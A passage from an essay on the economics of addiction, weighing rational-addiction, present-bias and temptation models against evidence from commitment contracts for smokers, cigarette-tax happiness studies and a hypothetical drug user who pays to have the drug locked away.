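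Loewenstein and his colleagues suggest that the same error could help explain why people start taking drugs they know are addictive. If the man counted only 35/60 of the later loss L, then L was between 3.4 and 5.1, and by his own values the first dose was a mistake. This is only an illustration, because the price of a dose measures craving, not the whole harm of dependence. A man who has never been dependent might underestimate that harm by far more, or might overestimate it because stories have frightened him.

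Thirteen people is a very small sample. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* appears to describe the same group, since the number of people, the drug and the eight weeks all match. The sample was also selected, because another 13 people began the study but failed their drug tests or did not come back. Those who finished also discounted future money and heroin more steeply when deprived, though the review did not find this effect consistently across studies.

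*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* (2021) offers newer evidence that craving changes what people will pay. Methadone patients bid for various items in the experiment. They generally bid less for items they associated more closely with drugs, as one might expect of people trying to quit, but this reluctance weakened when they were craving. The experiment measured their values at the time and did not ask them to predict anything, so it supports only part of the earlier finding.

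Young smokers' predictions about quitting come closer to the man's situation. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites a survey of American high-school seniors. Of those who smoked, 56 per cent said that they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent of these had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations did not predict who would quit, since 74 per cent of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. This favours a false belief or naive present bias over rational foresight, unless the teenagers were telling the interviewers what they thought they should.

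### Smokers who bet against themselves

An observer learns more from people who risk their own money to help themselves quit than from people who only say they want to. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer smokers a contract. Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it all to charity if they failed.

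Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed it. A rational smoker in the standard model has no reason to sign, because he can quit without the contract if quitting is worth it to him, and if it isn't, the contract only adds a penalty. The signers' average balance reached about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the same period.

These people were still smoking when they signed. They could still act against their future smoking, which would have been impossible if nicotine had completely overwritten their preferences. On the view that a person's own judgements should decide, they are unwilling addicts, and they backed their judgement with money.

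The other 89 per cent are harder to classify. In the group that received the offer, 73 per cent said they wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but only 18 per cent wanted to stop now. Some who declined may have been content to smoke, some may have expected to quit without help, and others may not have trusted the bank. So a refusal to sign is poor evidence that someone endorses their habit.

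Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their money. A fully sophisticated person would have expected to fail, so many of them probably knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. Giné and colleagues also suggest that some knew the odds and wanted to make a serious attempt.

It is less clear that the contract itself helped people quit. In surprise tests a year after the offer, people who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. In the largest round, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker, 18 per cent of the signers passed, compared with 11 per cent of those who declined and 8.5 per cent of the control group. Since nine in ten people declined, they accounted for about two-thirds of the offer group's lead over the control group. The offer may have encouraged them to quit even though they never signed,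 or this may be chance, as the difference in that round was not statistically significant.

Smokers were also more likely to sign the contract when a collector came every week to pick up their deposits (about 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without this service). A defender of the rational view could therefore say that some of them wanted a savings plan, although the bank paid no interest, partly to discourage people from using the contract that way. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts and that Zinman advised it.

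People also try to restrain habits that involve no drug. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment on smartphone use. When they paid people for a limited time to use social media less, use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it is habit-forming. When they let people set limits on their own future screen time, use fell substantially. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, a figure that assumes people judge better when they set a limit than when they later want to keep scrolling. Habit formation and a wish for restraint are therefore not peculiar to drugs, so an observer can't treat them as signs that a chemical has overwritten someone's values.

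### Happier with a higher tax

A tax on cigarettes is a restraint that smokers do not choose. How much they smoke does not show whether the tax helped them, but Gruber and Mullainathan point out that the accounts differ about how the smokers themselves should feel:

| Account of smoking | By the smoker's own lights, a higher tax makes him |
|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Worse off |
| Naive present bias | Worse off |
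| Sophisticated present bias | Better off |
| Temptation | Worse off |
| Cues that set off a hot mode | Worse off |

The sophisticated smoker gains because the tax acts partly like a contract, making him more likely to smoke as little in future as he now wants to. The naive smoker notices only the price, but he may gain too if we give his later health its full weight.

To test this, Gruber and Mullainathan used long-running surveys in which people in the United States and Canada reported how happy they were. States and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times. In each place, the economists compared likely smokers, predicted from their characteristics, with people unlikely to smoke, because a general change in local mood would affect both groups. In both countries, the likely smokers became happier when the tax rose. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's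 summary, other excise taxes had no such effect.

This is evidence for sophisticated present bias over all four of its rivals, which few of the other studies can provide. But Gruber and Mullainathan call the effects surprisingly large, and their size is a reason for suspicion. A rational smoker might also be happier years after a tax rise because his health has improved, even if he lost more happiness while going without than he gained later. Gruber and Mullainathan considered this explanation and concluded that their results did not fit it.

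The test assumes that happiness is what smokers value. This assumption is awkward when applied to other drugs, because a man who is happily dependent on heroin would also pass. It is also hard to reconcile with the Connecticut poll, in which most smokers opposed a tax rise that, according to these results, should have made them happier.

### Day 11

Suppose the man in the ten-day record was not permanently dependent. On day 11 he wakes up free of the drug, facing the same choices as on day 3, and he knows there will be another party on day 14. He gives up 0.4 to have someone put the drug out of his reach for good.

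An observer who records only whether the man took the drug each day would count one more refusal. The estimated liking would fall from 0.85 to ln(7/4), or about 0.56, and the observer would still conclude that the man likes the drug. The data would omit the payment, which is the most informative thing he has done.

With the payment included, several readings that fitted the first ten days equally well come apart:

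| Reading | Most he would pay on day 11 | Was the first dose a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, L between 2 and 3 | 0 | No |
| Naive present bias, b = 0.5 and L = 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Sophisticated present bias, b = 0.5 and L = 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Temptation | Whatever he would give to avoid the struggle | Not in the full sense |
| Cues | Whatever he would give to avoid a relapse | No |

If the man was rational, he should be looking forward to the party. If he has since learned that dependence is worse than he thought, he can stay away from the drug without paying anyone. So a false belief about L does not explain the payment either.

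Under present bias, the man's payment to have the drug locked away shows that L is more than 3, which the first ten days could not show. He would want it locked away only if a dose at the party looked bad to him from a distance. He must also expect to take the dose if the drug is not locked away, so bL is less than 3, and b is therefore below 1. An observer who assumes present bias can now conclude that the first dose was a mistake, but not how large a mistake, because a man with L = 10 and b = 0.25 would also pay at most 0.5.

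Someone who still thinks the man is rational could fairly say that he paid to reassure his wife or keep his job. We could test this by seeing whether he would pay in secret.

His choices on day 11 refute the claim that the drug permanently overwrote his values. But they support a weaker claim, that the drug controlled his choices only from day 5 to day 10. They agree with his choices on days 1 to 3, so the daily use in between looks like an interruption. The weaker claim still does not explain why he needs the lock. If his original values guide his choices again, he can refuse the drug at the party, unless whatever went wrong on day 4 could go wrong again.

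The man may instead have had two genuine sets of values, one before the drug and one while dependent, and the payment fits this reading too. On day 8 he might have paid just as much to keep the drug within reach. *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit* (Ainslie, 2017) describes a person's present and future selves as in limited warfare, with no higher self to judge between them. If Ainslie is right, the man's preferences on day 11 prevailed, but it takes a further argument to show that they should have.

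Ainslie also offers a better explanation of days 5 to 10 than present bias gave on its own. He thinks that people treat today's choice as a test of what they will do in future. Suppose that each dose gives a pleasure of 2 now and a loss of 3 later, and that b = 0.5. Taken alone, today's dose is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the man takes it. If he believes that his choice today will settle the next nine days as well, taking it is worth

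0.5 + 9 × 0.5 × (2 − 3) = −4

so he abstains. He might then tell himself that a party doesn't count, take the drug on day 4, and find the next morning that he no longer trusts his own resolve. Each dose is now worth 0.5 again, and he takes it every day. His values have not changed, and the drug has had no lasting effect on him. By day 11 he has good reason to rely on a lock instead of willpower.

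People who let the man's own judgements decide have the most reason to welcome day 11. Watson's test, which permanent dependence had blocked, now works, because the man has lived in both conditions and has backed his opinion with a payment. Real users do something similar. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* reports that people who have been clean for years still go to support groups that tell them nothing new, and that some addicts say they are making a mistake even while taking the drug. But the payment is still only behaviour, and a man who longed for dependence and always planned against his own wishes would also have paid.

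If the change is irrecoverable, there is no day 11, and once the man is dependent, nobody can offer him a lock while his original values are guiding his choices. An observer could have offered him one on day 2 and, if he paid for it, should count that as strong evidence. If the drug controls him only partly, he might still sign a contract like the one in the Philippines.

Otherwise the observer has to rely on people who did recover, who are not a fair sample. Heyman reports that people who quit are more likely to be married and better educated, and less likely to have other psychiatric problems. The drug may also have affected them differently. Former users who are glad they stopped can tell us what it is like to recover from dependence, but their experience is by definition different from that of someone whose values the drug has permanently overwritten.
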